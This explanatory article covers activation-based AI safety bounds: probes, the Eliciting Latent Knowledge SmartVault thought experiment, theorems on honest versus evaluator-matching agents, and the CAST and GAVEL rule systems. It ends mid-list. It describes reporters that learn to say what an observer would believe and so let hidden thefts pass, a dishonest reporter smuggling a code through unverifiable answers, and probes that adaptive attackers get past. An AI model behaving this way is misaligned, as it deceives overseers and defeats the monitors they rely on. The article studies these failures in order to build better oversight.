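# Writing safety bounds for an AI in the concepts it has learned for itself

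## What it means to write a safety bound in a model's own concepts

A safety bound is a rule that forbids or stops certain knowledge, thoughts or actions in an AI system, whatever the system's motives. Developers usually write these rules in human categories. For example, a model should not help with fraud or know certain parts of virology. But a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may not divide the world into the same categories. As training adjusts billions of numbers in the network so that it predicts text well, the network forms internal patterns, some close to human concepts and some not. Researchers can now detect many of these patterns while a model runs, so a developer could define a rule in terms of these patterns instead of human categories.

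Writing a safety bound in a model's own concepts would take two translations: turning what people want forbidden into a condition on the model's internal patterns, and working out what a given condition forbids. Researchers call the concepts and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world its ontology. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted its first technical report to the difficulty of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

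Whether a network "has concepts" in the full sense is an open question. A talk abstract that has not been peer reviewed, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. Even if a network lacks concepts in the full sense, a safety bound needs only an internal pattern that reliably accompanies what people want to forbid.

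### Activations, directions and regions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates these numbers, which are called activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, so whatever the model has computed about a token at a given layer corresponds to a position in that space.

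Much research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern idea to older word models, in which subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". That shared difference can be treated as a direction from female to male. To measure how strongly a text expresses the concept, a computer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products.

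The survey distinguishes a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them that way. The strong claim is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak claim still stands, partly because it is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues warn that finding a direction in one model, at one layer, with one set of examples, does not guarantee a similar direction in the next model, which matters for anyone building a safety bound.

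A concept can also be a region. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts form convex regions, meaning that anything lying between two examples of a concept is also an example. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested networks for this in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. For one of their two measures, they took two inputs that a network puts in the same class, marked ten points on the straight line between their activations, ran each point through the remaining layers and counted how many stayed in the class. They found approximate convexity in networks for images, sound, body movement and text. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so "A and B" forms a convex region, but "A or B" may not. A list of forbidden subjects joins its items with "or", so it may not form a convex region even if each subject does.

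### Native features and probes

A small network that plays the board game Othello shows how a network's concepts can differ from the ones an onlooker would choose. Its makers trained it only on sequences of moves, to predict legal next moves, and never told it that a board exists. It has eight layers and 512 activations per move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) searched those activations for the board using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a labelled concept in a model's activations. A linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activations, reached about 75% accuracy when the labels for each square were "black", "white" and "empty". When the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose above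 99%.

The probe alone shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, as though the disc there belonged to the other player. Judged against the altered board, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 2.7 errors without the push and 0.1 with it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned highly similar board features.

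"Mine" and "yours" are native features of the Othello network, meaning patterns in its activations that it learned in training without anyone prescribing them. People needed labels to find these patterns, which were already in the network.

Some commercial systems already use probes as safeguards. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the model's activations at a middle layer and fit the probe to the labels. In the simplest version, the probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the average of the activations over all tokens, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. The system intervenes when the score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, exceeds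 a threshold $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the bound wrongly flags. This trade-off is especially difficult in cybersecurity because defenders ask much the same questions as attackers.

Running the probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. It works least well on input unlike its training data. In a long document, a few harmful lines hardly change an average over all the tokens, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring passages.

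### One bound in two forms

Suppose the intended bound is "do not help anyone make a pathogen more transmissible". A developer who thinks in terms of subjects might start from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for weapons-relevant biology. Its six headings include "dual-use virology", "viral vector research" and "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter from this subject matter. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents associated with the test, then searched a training set for texts containing two or more of the terms.

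A developer who thinks in activations would look for native features instead. Imagine that one direction, $w_a$, responds to the alteration of an organism's traits and another, $w_b$, to spread from host to host. Both are invented here for illustration. The bound could then be a joint condition at some layer:

| | List of subjects | Condition on activations |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Six headings and a list of key terms | $w_a \cdot x > \tau_a$ and $w_b \cdot x > \tau_b$ |
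| What sets it off | Words in a text | The network's internal state as it handles the text |
| What a newcomer learns by reading it | Roughly which topics are off limits | Nothing, until someone establishes what $w_a$ and $w_b$ respond to |

The last row is a heavy price, so there had better be good reasons to pay it.

Subject headings are a poor guide to what is dangerous. Used alone in the late stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list removed 9.36% of documents. When a trained classifier reviewed those documents, it passed nearly half of them as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering by subject can also miss danger. Models that had never seen the filtered material could still answer questions about it when the prompt supplied the relevant passage, so keeping a subject out of training does not determine what a model will do when it encounters that subject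 later.

The headings also don't follow what a network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research that reverse-engineers neural networks, gives the example of image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A rule about fish enforced through that pattern would depend partly on whether the image shows fingers.

A model's native features can also be much more robust to rewording than a keyword filter, which matches strings and so misses paraphrases and translations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text saying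 it was the bridge. Other features in the same model are broader than any everyday category, such as one for transit infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and also wormholes. However, Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, so native features probably help more against ordinary paraphrase than against determined evasion.

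The third reason is that a condition on activations takes effect whether the user is malicious, the model has acquired a bad goal or a harmless task has become dangerous, so nobody has to work out which happened. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises an extreme version, in which designers confine an AI's ontology to fundamental physics so that it could not easily model human psychology and use that knowledge to manipulate people. The essay also notes that a system unable to form new concepts may be unable to learn much, while one that can form them may reorganise its ontology, so that a rule written in the old concepts no longer catches what it was meant to catch.

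### Specification and audit

Specification means turning what people want to forbid into a condition on a model's activations. Audit means working out what such a condition forbids and permits, in terms people can judge.

As a harmless exercise, suppose a network trained on Othello must not move while black holds the corner A1. The network has no good linear feature for "black", so the person specifying the rule must know that black's discs count as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even ones, and must write the condition to switch accordingly. An auditor who is given a different condition, "stop when the 'mine' score at A1 is high", has to discover that it stops the network whenever the player whose turn it is holds the corner, whether that player is black or white. Both translations are feasible here because the network is tiny and the game provides perfect labels.

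With larger systems, one translation can succeed while the other fails. Google's best probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers and used a small fraction of the compute, so on the test data they forbid roughly the right things. But a person who opens such a probe finds only columns of weights, with no written rule that allows scanning one's own network and forbids breaking into someone else's. Tests exposed the probes' weakness on long inputs, which a person would have had little chance of finding by reading the weights.

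The opposite failure is more deceptive, because an auditor can understand every word of the written rule and still be wrong about what the system forbids. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that companies use to check a model's output against written rules. If a rule requires a firm to delete personal data within ninety days and the firm kept it for four hundred, a detector correctly flags the violation. It also flags the identical case after the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Some of these detectors never receive the rule, so the result is unsurprising for them. But one that does receive it pointed to the right clause between 91% and 95% of the time and still barely changed its verdict when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive one. The researchers' own activation probe, which takes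 little compute, failed in the same way. Only slower, step-by-step reasoning by a model avoided the problem.

Naming a native feature can mislead in the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts their examples came from. The review advises treating any such description as a hypothesis until it has predicted how the network behaves.

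### Where the vocabulary can come from

The most conservative approach is to write the bound in human words. People choose the concepts they care about, collect examples of each, and use them to locate the concepts in the model's activations. This can go wrong where the network's concepts differ from the human ones, as with black and white in Othello. Developers can also label whole cases as safe or unsafe, without naming the concepts involved, and then fit a region of activation space around each group. The labels reflect human judgement, but the resulting boundary may not match anything people could name.

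Other researchers first break the network's activations into components and then ask what each one does. Their most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Naming the features afterwards carries the risk that the BERT experiment illustrates.

Some of the concepts found in a model may have no existing name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, distinguish concepts that only people have, those that only machines have and those that both appear to share, and they expect even the shared ones to differ on close inspection. They prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", so that readers don't assume the network's concept is the same as the human one. For concepts that people lack altogether, they propose coining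 new words and teaching them. Their example is whatever concept lay behind the 37th move of the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and which nobody has yet fully explained.

Whichever of these sources a developer uses, the value of the bound depends on three things. The first is whether its vocabulary comes from people, labels or the network. The second is how well it holds, including how much forbidden material it lets through, how many harmless cases it flags, and how it performs on unfamiliar inputs and under attack. The third is who can check it. If only the developer's own interpretability team can read a condition, a regulator has to take that team's word for what it forbids.

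## The diamond in the vault: why correct labels do not fix a translation

Developers often specify a safety bound by example, training a probe or another detector on cases that people have labelled. Even when every label is correct, the labels may not determine what the detector learns to detect. Two different conditions on a model's activations can agree on every case that people can judge but differ on cases that they can't. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem with a thought experiment about a diamond.

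### The predictor and the reporter

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI does it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

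Nobody can follow most of the action sequences the search considers. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or feed the camera a picture of an untouched room. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could well choose such a plan. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works against plans that can defeat every sensor people install.

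Information about the theft should be somewhere inside the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call the problem of getting truthful answers from the reporter eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means that the camera doesn't show the knowledge.

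An obvious way to train the reporter is to use simple scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in complicated ones. To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for facts or quantities, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire, and whose arrows show which depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate probabilities for the others, which is called inference. The human's net contains familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber", while the predictor's contains whatever nodes training produced.

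A direct translator converts the values the predictor has inferred for its own nodes into values for the human's nodes. Suppose the human has one node for the diamond's location, with the options "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching option.

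A human simulator uses only the actions and the videos. It runs them through a copy of the human's net and reports what a person who watched the video would conclude. In the training scenes, people can tell what happened by watching, so the human simulator gives the same correct answers as the direct translator. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and so fits the data better than the direct translator.

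Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets. They use the simple case as a counterexample because a training method that is supposed to work whatever a network's internal structure should also work when that structure is simple.

### Two bounds that agree wherever people can check

We can turn the reporter into a safety bound by making the system stop when the reporter answers that the diamond is gone. With the direct translator, the system stops if the model represents the diamond as gone, while with the human simulator it stops if an observer would say the diamond is gone.

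| Diamond | Camera | Tampering | Can people label it? | Stop if the model represents it as gone | Stop if an observer would say it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Honest | None | Yes | Continue | Continue |
| Gone | Honest | None | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Gone | Tampered with | Visible | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Gone | Tampered with | Hidden | No | **Stop** | **Continue** |

The diamond could also be safe even though the picture of it is doctored. If the doctoring is hidden, both bounds let the plan continue. If it is visible, an observer may be unsure whether the diamond is safe, and careful developers would leave the case out of their data.

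Training a reporter $R$ means minimising its total error on the labelled cases, $L(R) = \sum_i \ell(R(x_i), y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a case, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. Both reporters have a total error of zero. They would also both be right about a million more open thefts, so collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A label for the bottom row would, but nobody can supply it.

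The bottom row is also where the bound matters most. The observer's version stops a plan that steals the diamond openly but allows one that steals it invisibly, so a system searching for permitted plans has an incentive to find invisible thefts. An auditor who tests the bound on cases with known answers would pass either version, because known answers come only from the upper rows.

### Looking for better labels

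Christiano and colleagues next try to get labels for cases an observer would misjudge. One source is a person who operates the vault and deliberately tampers with it. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

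However, a reporter can simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter gets every training case right and fails only when a plan relies on something outside human knowledge. For example, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no human understands.

Using AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor has learned might take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection even while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do science well. They want a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because developers may not use one that takes much more. Gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which networks learn, may find useful knowledge with less computation than any process that also makes it understandable.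 A future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

The last attempt, a speculative scheme called imitative generalization, lets people adopt what gradient descent finds. It searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that gives the best predictions, using a learned model of how a person with AI assistance would make predictions after each change. Ideally, people would keep their old nodes for diamonds and robbers and gain new ones for the behaviour of transistors, so that they could recognise the hidden tampering and label it.

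But the search selects only for good predictions and does nothing to preserve the familiar nodes. The best net may contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". It may also keep the names but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. A person who adopted such a net could predict the video extremely well without knowing how to answer the question about the diamond.

At this point people cannot produce better labels, because doing so would require the translation that the labels were supposed to teach. Christiano and colleagues call this an "ontology mismatch", and call the task of finding the correspondence between the two nets "ontology identification".

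Christiano and colleagues don't regard the task as hopeless. They compare it to being given the code for our universe by aliens who simulate it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules on their own, but with the code they might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to people and chairs. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that hope, and want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any neural net they were given.

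### Three kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is easiest to picture when the AI works at a lower level than people do. For instance, the AI might represent only atoms, while people think of solid objects and flowing liquids. A bound about the diamond would then be a condition on a huge number of atoms, which would be definite but laborious to write down. Christiano and colleagues find this example helpful but think the problem is unlikely to arise.

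An AI might also model the world at a higher level, making long-range predictions from principles about how ideas spread through societies without ever representing what any individual wants or believes. A rule such as "do not act against this person's wishes" would then have no obvious counterpart in the AI's concepts. The AI might still predict very well what the person would say about their wishes, so a reporter trained on labels might learn to report what the person would say rather than what they want.

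Christiano and colleagues worry most about a "messy" mismatch, which fits neither description. A network might mix general habits of reasoning with particular beliefs, or use a tangle of correlations that has no levels at all. They point out that researchers recognise some of what goes on inside large language models but fail to recognise much more. They think these models may mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the processing may be alien and have no short explanation. The messy case is the hardest for a safety bound because people would not know what kind of condition to look for. Much of the rest of this subject depends on how common messy mismatches are, and researchers who study natural latents are looking for conditions under which two vocabularies must share a concept.

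Peter de Blanc had described a related problem ten years earlier, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an agent's goal refers to the states or objects in its model of the world, and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything. The agent then cannot plan until it has translated the goal into the new model. De Blanc tried to do this for small, finite models by looking for maps between the old and new states under which each model behaves as much like the other as possible. His agent has access to both models and must preserve its own goal. With a safety bound, the old model is in people's heads and the new one is in a network, so nobody can compare them directly.

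### Preferring one reporter to another

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, some other property might. Developers could train the reporter to minimise

$$L(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on some property of the reporter besides its answers and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Both reporters make no errors, so training should end with whichever has the smaller penalty. The problem is to find an $\Omega$ that is always smaller for the direct translator.

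Penalizing complexity looks promising because a human simulator has to contain the entire human net and a procedure for doing inference in it, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes.

A complexity penalty that works on small models could fail on larger ones, even if the labels stay the same. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, so it stays at some constant $K$ however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator's complexity $T(n)$ tends to grow with the predictor's size $n$, with no obvious upper limit. For example, to report how many people are in a room, the translator may need only a short translation if the predictor works with solid bodies. If the predictor works with molecules, atoms or physical fields, the translator has to connect them to people through more and more layers. Once $T(n)$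 exceeds $K$, the penalty favours the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time. The predictor has already done the difficult inference about what happened, and the direct translator can reuse it, while the human simulator has to do its own inference for every question. But this penalty also becomes less reliable as the predictor grows, because in a predictor with ten trillion nodes, even a simple question may require looking at a great many of them. If inference in the human net took a fixed amount of time, the human simulator would again get the smaller penalty once the predictor was large enough.

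But that time isn't fixed, since the real world contains inference problems of practically unlimited difficulty. The training data would have to include difficult problems that the direct translator solves with less computation than the other reporter. An encrypted message would not help, because neither reporter could decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues could neither show that suitable training data exist nor rule it out.

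They also consider penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator relies on the predicted video, which comes last, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens, so the human simulator can answer earlier than the direct translator.

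In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. The prize-winning proposals survived the counterexamples ARC had published so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One prize-winning idea, from Sam Marks, uses a series of attempted thefts in which a robber raises a false screen in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it rises between two frames, unseen by the camera. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well, while a direct translator's answers hardly change. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely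 move. The idea fails if the predictor stores facts in something like sentences. Adding the equivalent of "not" would then barely change the activations even though they now described a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers should jump too.

Other entrants suggested training a series of gradually stronger predictors and adapting the reporter at each step. For a simple predictor, honest translation might be the easiest way to answer, and small updates might be enough to keep the reporter honest as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers share this optimism, but replies that a predictor may at some point acquire a completely different way of predicting, with no intermediate stage. The reporter then needs a whole new translation for that part, and simulating a human may be easier than learning one. A developer who carries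 a safety bound over from one model version to the next is making much the same assumption that the model will change gradually.

Another group of proposals would reward reporters whose answers are useful to another AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. But a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its answers. For example, nobody can check what it reports about the far side of the moon, so it could use those details to pass on anything the other AI needs.

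These arguments are all about what could happen, and they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator in practice. The counterexamples also become more contrived as the proposals improve. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

### The 2026 theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize part of the argument using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and score. An agent observes some facts $o$, receives a question about a variable $Y$ and gives an answer $D$. An evaluator forms its own best guess $E$, and the agent scores 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise.

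An answer is truthful if $D = Y$. It is honest if no other value of $Y$ is more probable according to the agent's own model $A$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = D \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

An evaluation simulator always gives the answer that the evaluator would consider right. It generalises the human simulator to any evaluator, human or not. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it gets the best possible score in all the circumstances being considered.

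Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what the agent observes, should differ from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gets a higher score by matching the evaluator. Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, provided that the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's decision doesn't influence the other variables that determine its score. A reporter that only answers questions can satisfy the last condition, but the part of the SmartVault that moves things around probably wouldn't.

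Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. It has four conditions:

- The training circumstances are only some of the possible ones.
- The training objective follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in training and is wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that behaves optimally in training.

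Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares an agent that aims to state the truth with one that aims to match the evaluator. Their best policies are identical throughout training, so an indifferent training method may produce either. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion, and this would show only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

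The title is broader than the result. Theorem 5.2 shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The theorem also depends mainly on the condition about indifference, which the penalties that Christiano and colleagues discuss are meant to make false. If someone found a penalty that reliably favoured the direct translator, the theorem would not apply. So it confirms that correct feedback alone is insufficient, but it doesn't show that every method of eliciting latent knowledge must fail.

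Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Their agent can be wrong or dishonest about the diamond, but it always has a variable for it. They acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch, and they ask what an honest answer would be if a question referred to nothing in the agent's model. Their theorems show that labels can underdetermine a translation even in the easier situation, where the two vocabularies match perfectly, but they are not a formal treatment of vanishing nodes.

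### Whether reading the activations avoids the problem

Friedl and colleagues don't settle whether Theorem 5.2 applies to a safety bound that reads activations, and so is not based on behaviour alone. Their training objectives depend only on variables the developers can observe, they treat an AI's beliefs as normally hidden, and they mention feedback from interpretability tools as future work. What follows is therefore inference from the two papers.

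Access to the activations does not solve the problem, because the SmartVault's reporter already reads the predictor's internal state. Suppose the predictor has one direction $w_g$ for "the diamond is gone" and another, $w_b$, for "an observer will believe it is gone". On all the labelled cases, the two scores rise and fall together, so a probe trained on those labels could learn $w_g$, $w_b$ or a mixture such as $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_g + w_b)$. In a hidden theft, only $w_g$ responds, so the mixture gives about half its usual score and may not reach the threshold. The probe's accuracy on the labelled data would not show this flaw. Tools that put activations into words are also reporters, and training them only on questions with known answers leaves the same ambiguity.

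But activations offer evidence besides labels. A developer who suspects that there are two directions can look for both and change one at a time, as Nanda and colleagues altered one square of the Othello board. If pushing activations along $w_g$ changes the predictions about what later happens to the diamond, while pushing them along $w_b$ changes only the predictions about what people do and say, the developer has evidence that no set of labels contained.

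This works better as a test than as a training target. Abram Demski, an entrant for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prizes, proposed using the reporter to define such interventions and asking people whether the results were plausible. ARC replied that a reporter could learn to detect the intervention and simulate what a human would expect to follow from it. A probe not trained against the test has had less opportunity to learn to do this.

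Developers could also train several detectors that all fit the labels and halt the system whenever any of them responds. The Alignment Research Center points out that requiring different reporters to agree helps only if one of them is already a direct translator. Likewise, the combined bound catches the hidden theft if one detector follows $w_g$, but adding detectors doesn't help if they all follow $w_b$. Each extra detector also adds its own false positives.

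### Can any labels be made true?

The argument so far assumes that a correct translation exists, which a sceptic could deny. A network's internal state differs slightly for each input, so anyone can write a table that assigns "gone" or "present" to each state and makes every label come out true. They could do the same if all the labels were swapped. Matching the labels would then show only that the interpreter had enough freedom to fit them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a general version of this argument famous around 1980, when he argued that fixing which sentences are true does not fix what their words refer to.

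One reply is to limit how complicated the interpretation may be. This rules out the silliest interpretations, such as a table with a separate entry for every state, which gives no output for a state it doesn't list. A short rule that also gets new cases right is much harder to find. But the limit isn't enough on its own, because with a large predictor the correct translation may itself be longer than a description of what people would say.

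A better reply appeals to what the network's success depends on. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a model "knows" a better answer than the one it gives. The question is about something definite in the world, and the model can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases. Some feature of its computation also tracks the thing in question, and its predictions are accurate because of that tracking. They wrote this list to judge counterexamples, but it also serves as an answer to the sceptic. The predictor's performance does not depend on the meanings in an arbitrary table. If it predicts the camera's picture correctly because some feature tracks whether the thief has left a fake, there is a fact about which feature that is.

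Christiano and colleagues don't claim that all these signs are necessary for knowledge, and they admit they have no way to test for them in an arbitrary network. The reply gives a reason to believe that a correct translation exists, but no method for finding it.

Christiano and colleagues also restrict themselves to questions with clear answers. Suppose people still believed that miasma, or bad air, caused the flu, and asked an AI that represented viruses whether miasma was present at a party. If ten guests caught the flu, "yes" would be a reasonable translation, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner had made the guests ill, "yes" would be wrong even though the pattern looked the same. Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma against a method, because the human concept is too poor to settle such cases. A developer may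 not be able to set these cases aside, since people could easily write a safety bound around a concept as flawed as miasma without realising it.

Even where a correct translation exists, it is unclear how far people can extend it automatically. A hypothetical method of automated ontology identification starts with correct labels for some easy cases and has two guarantees. It never answers "yes, the diamond is safe" when the diamond isn't, and it always finds at least one new case where it can correctly answer "yes". People could add the new cases to the labels and run the method again. If they could repeat this until no cases remained, a small set of ordinary labels would determine how the concept applies everywhere.

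That conclusion is hard to believe, because extending a concept can depend on what people care about. If every molecule in a diamond were replaced with its mirror image, it would still be a good diamond. A dog changed the same way would look healthy and then starve, because its body could no longer use the food on Earth. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't obviously show that this change matters for dogs but not for diamonds.

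This does not prove that automated ontology identification is impossible. Each round might add only a trivial variation on an old case, so that the process goes on forever without covering everything. The assumption that the predictor always computes something useful for the next round may also be too strong. People can also teach each other concepts from a few examples.

A safety bound can avoid part of the difficulty because it doesn't have to classify every case. It can permit a plan only when the diamond is clearly safe and stop the system whenever the answer is unclear, leaving people to decide about the mirror-imaged dog. This raises the false positive rate, and the further a model's concepts are from human ones, the more often the answer will be unclear.

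## GAVEL: readable rules over a language model's activations

Many safety bounds concern things that people recognise easily, such as a threat or a request for someone's bank details. The diamond problem, by contrast, arises where people can't tell whether the thing they want to forbid has happened. When people can recognise the concepts, they can supply plenty of correct labels, and the practical problem is to combine the labelled concepts into a rule that others can read. In *GAVEL* (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic), Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a detector for 23 such concepts and let developers write rules over them using "and", "or" and "not".

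GAVEL takes its idea of readable rules from cybersecurity, where defenders share written rules for tools such as Snort and YARA, which look for signs of known attacks. It mainly criticizes existing activation detectors for being trained on broad collections of harmful text. For example, a detector trained on hate speech may also flag a harmless conversation about an ethnic group's culture, because ethnicity comes up throughout the training data. GAVEL treats ethnicity and hate speech as separate concepts, so a rule can require both.

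### The forerunner: refusing by topic

Two years earlier, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) had written simpler rules over activations in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. Their method, CAST, builds on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations while it runs. To find numbers that cause refusal, they paired 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"), and took the direction along which the two sets of activations differed most. Adding this direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, such as one to name two countries that use the euro.

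CAST therefore adds a switch. The researchers find a second direction $c$, the condition vector, by comparing the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones. If $h$ is the model's current activation and $v$ is the refusal direction, the new activation is

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and $f(h)$ is either 1 or 0, depending on how closely $h$ lines up with $c$. A computer search picks the layer, the threshold and whether the switch turns on above or below it. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, it turned on at layer 7 when the score fell below 0.048. So even with a condition vector labelled "harmful", a reader can't assume that a high score means harm.

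With the switch in place, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful test prompts, up from 19.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Lee and colleagues then made condition vectors for five topics: hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and planning crimes. They could combine these into rules such as "if the prompt is about hate speech or legal opinions, refuse". They could also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversed conditions also worked on topics left out of training, such as gambling and malware. But confining a model to legal opinions was less effective than confining it to hate speech, which is further in meaning from the other topics.

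Researchers still use CAST as a comparison, for example in *PatchBench* (2026) and *C-ΔΘ* (2026). *C-ΔΘ* points out that CAST's published code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. The code therefore can't respond to something that first appears in the model's answer. A CAST condition is also usually a whole topic or class of prompts, while GAVEL uses smaller concepts and checks them throughout the answer.

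### How GAVEL finds its elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues call their 23 concepts cognitive elements. An element can be something the model does or a subject it deals with, and they sort them into four groups:

- **Instructions to the user:** buy, click or enter, download or install, go somewhere, grant or approve, provide or give, send or transfer.
- **Tasks:** create content, build trust, write a database query in the language SQL.
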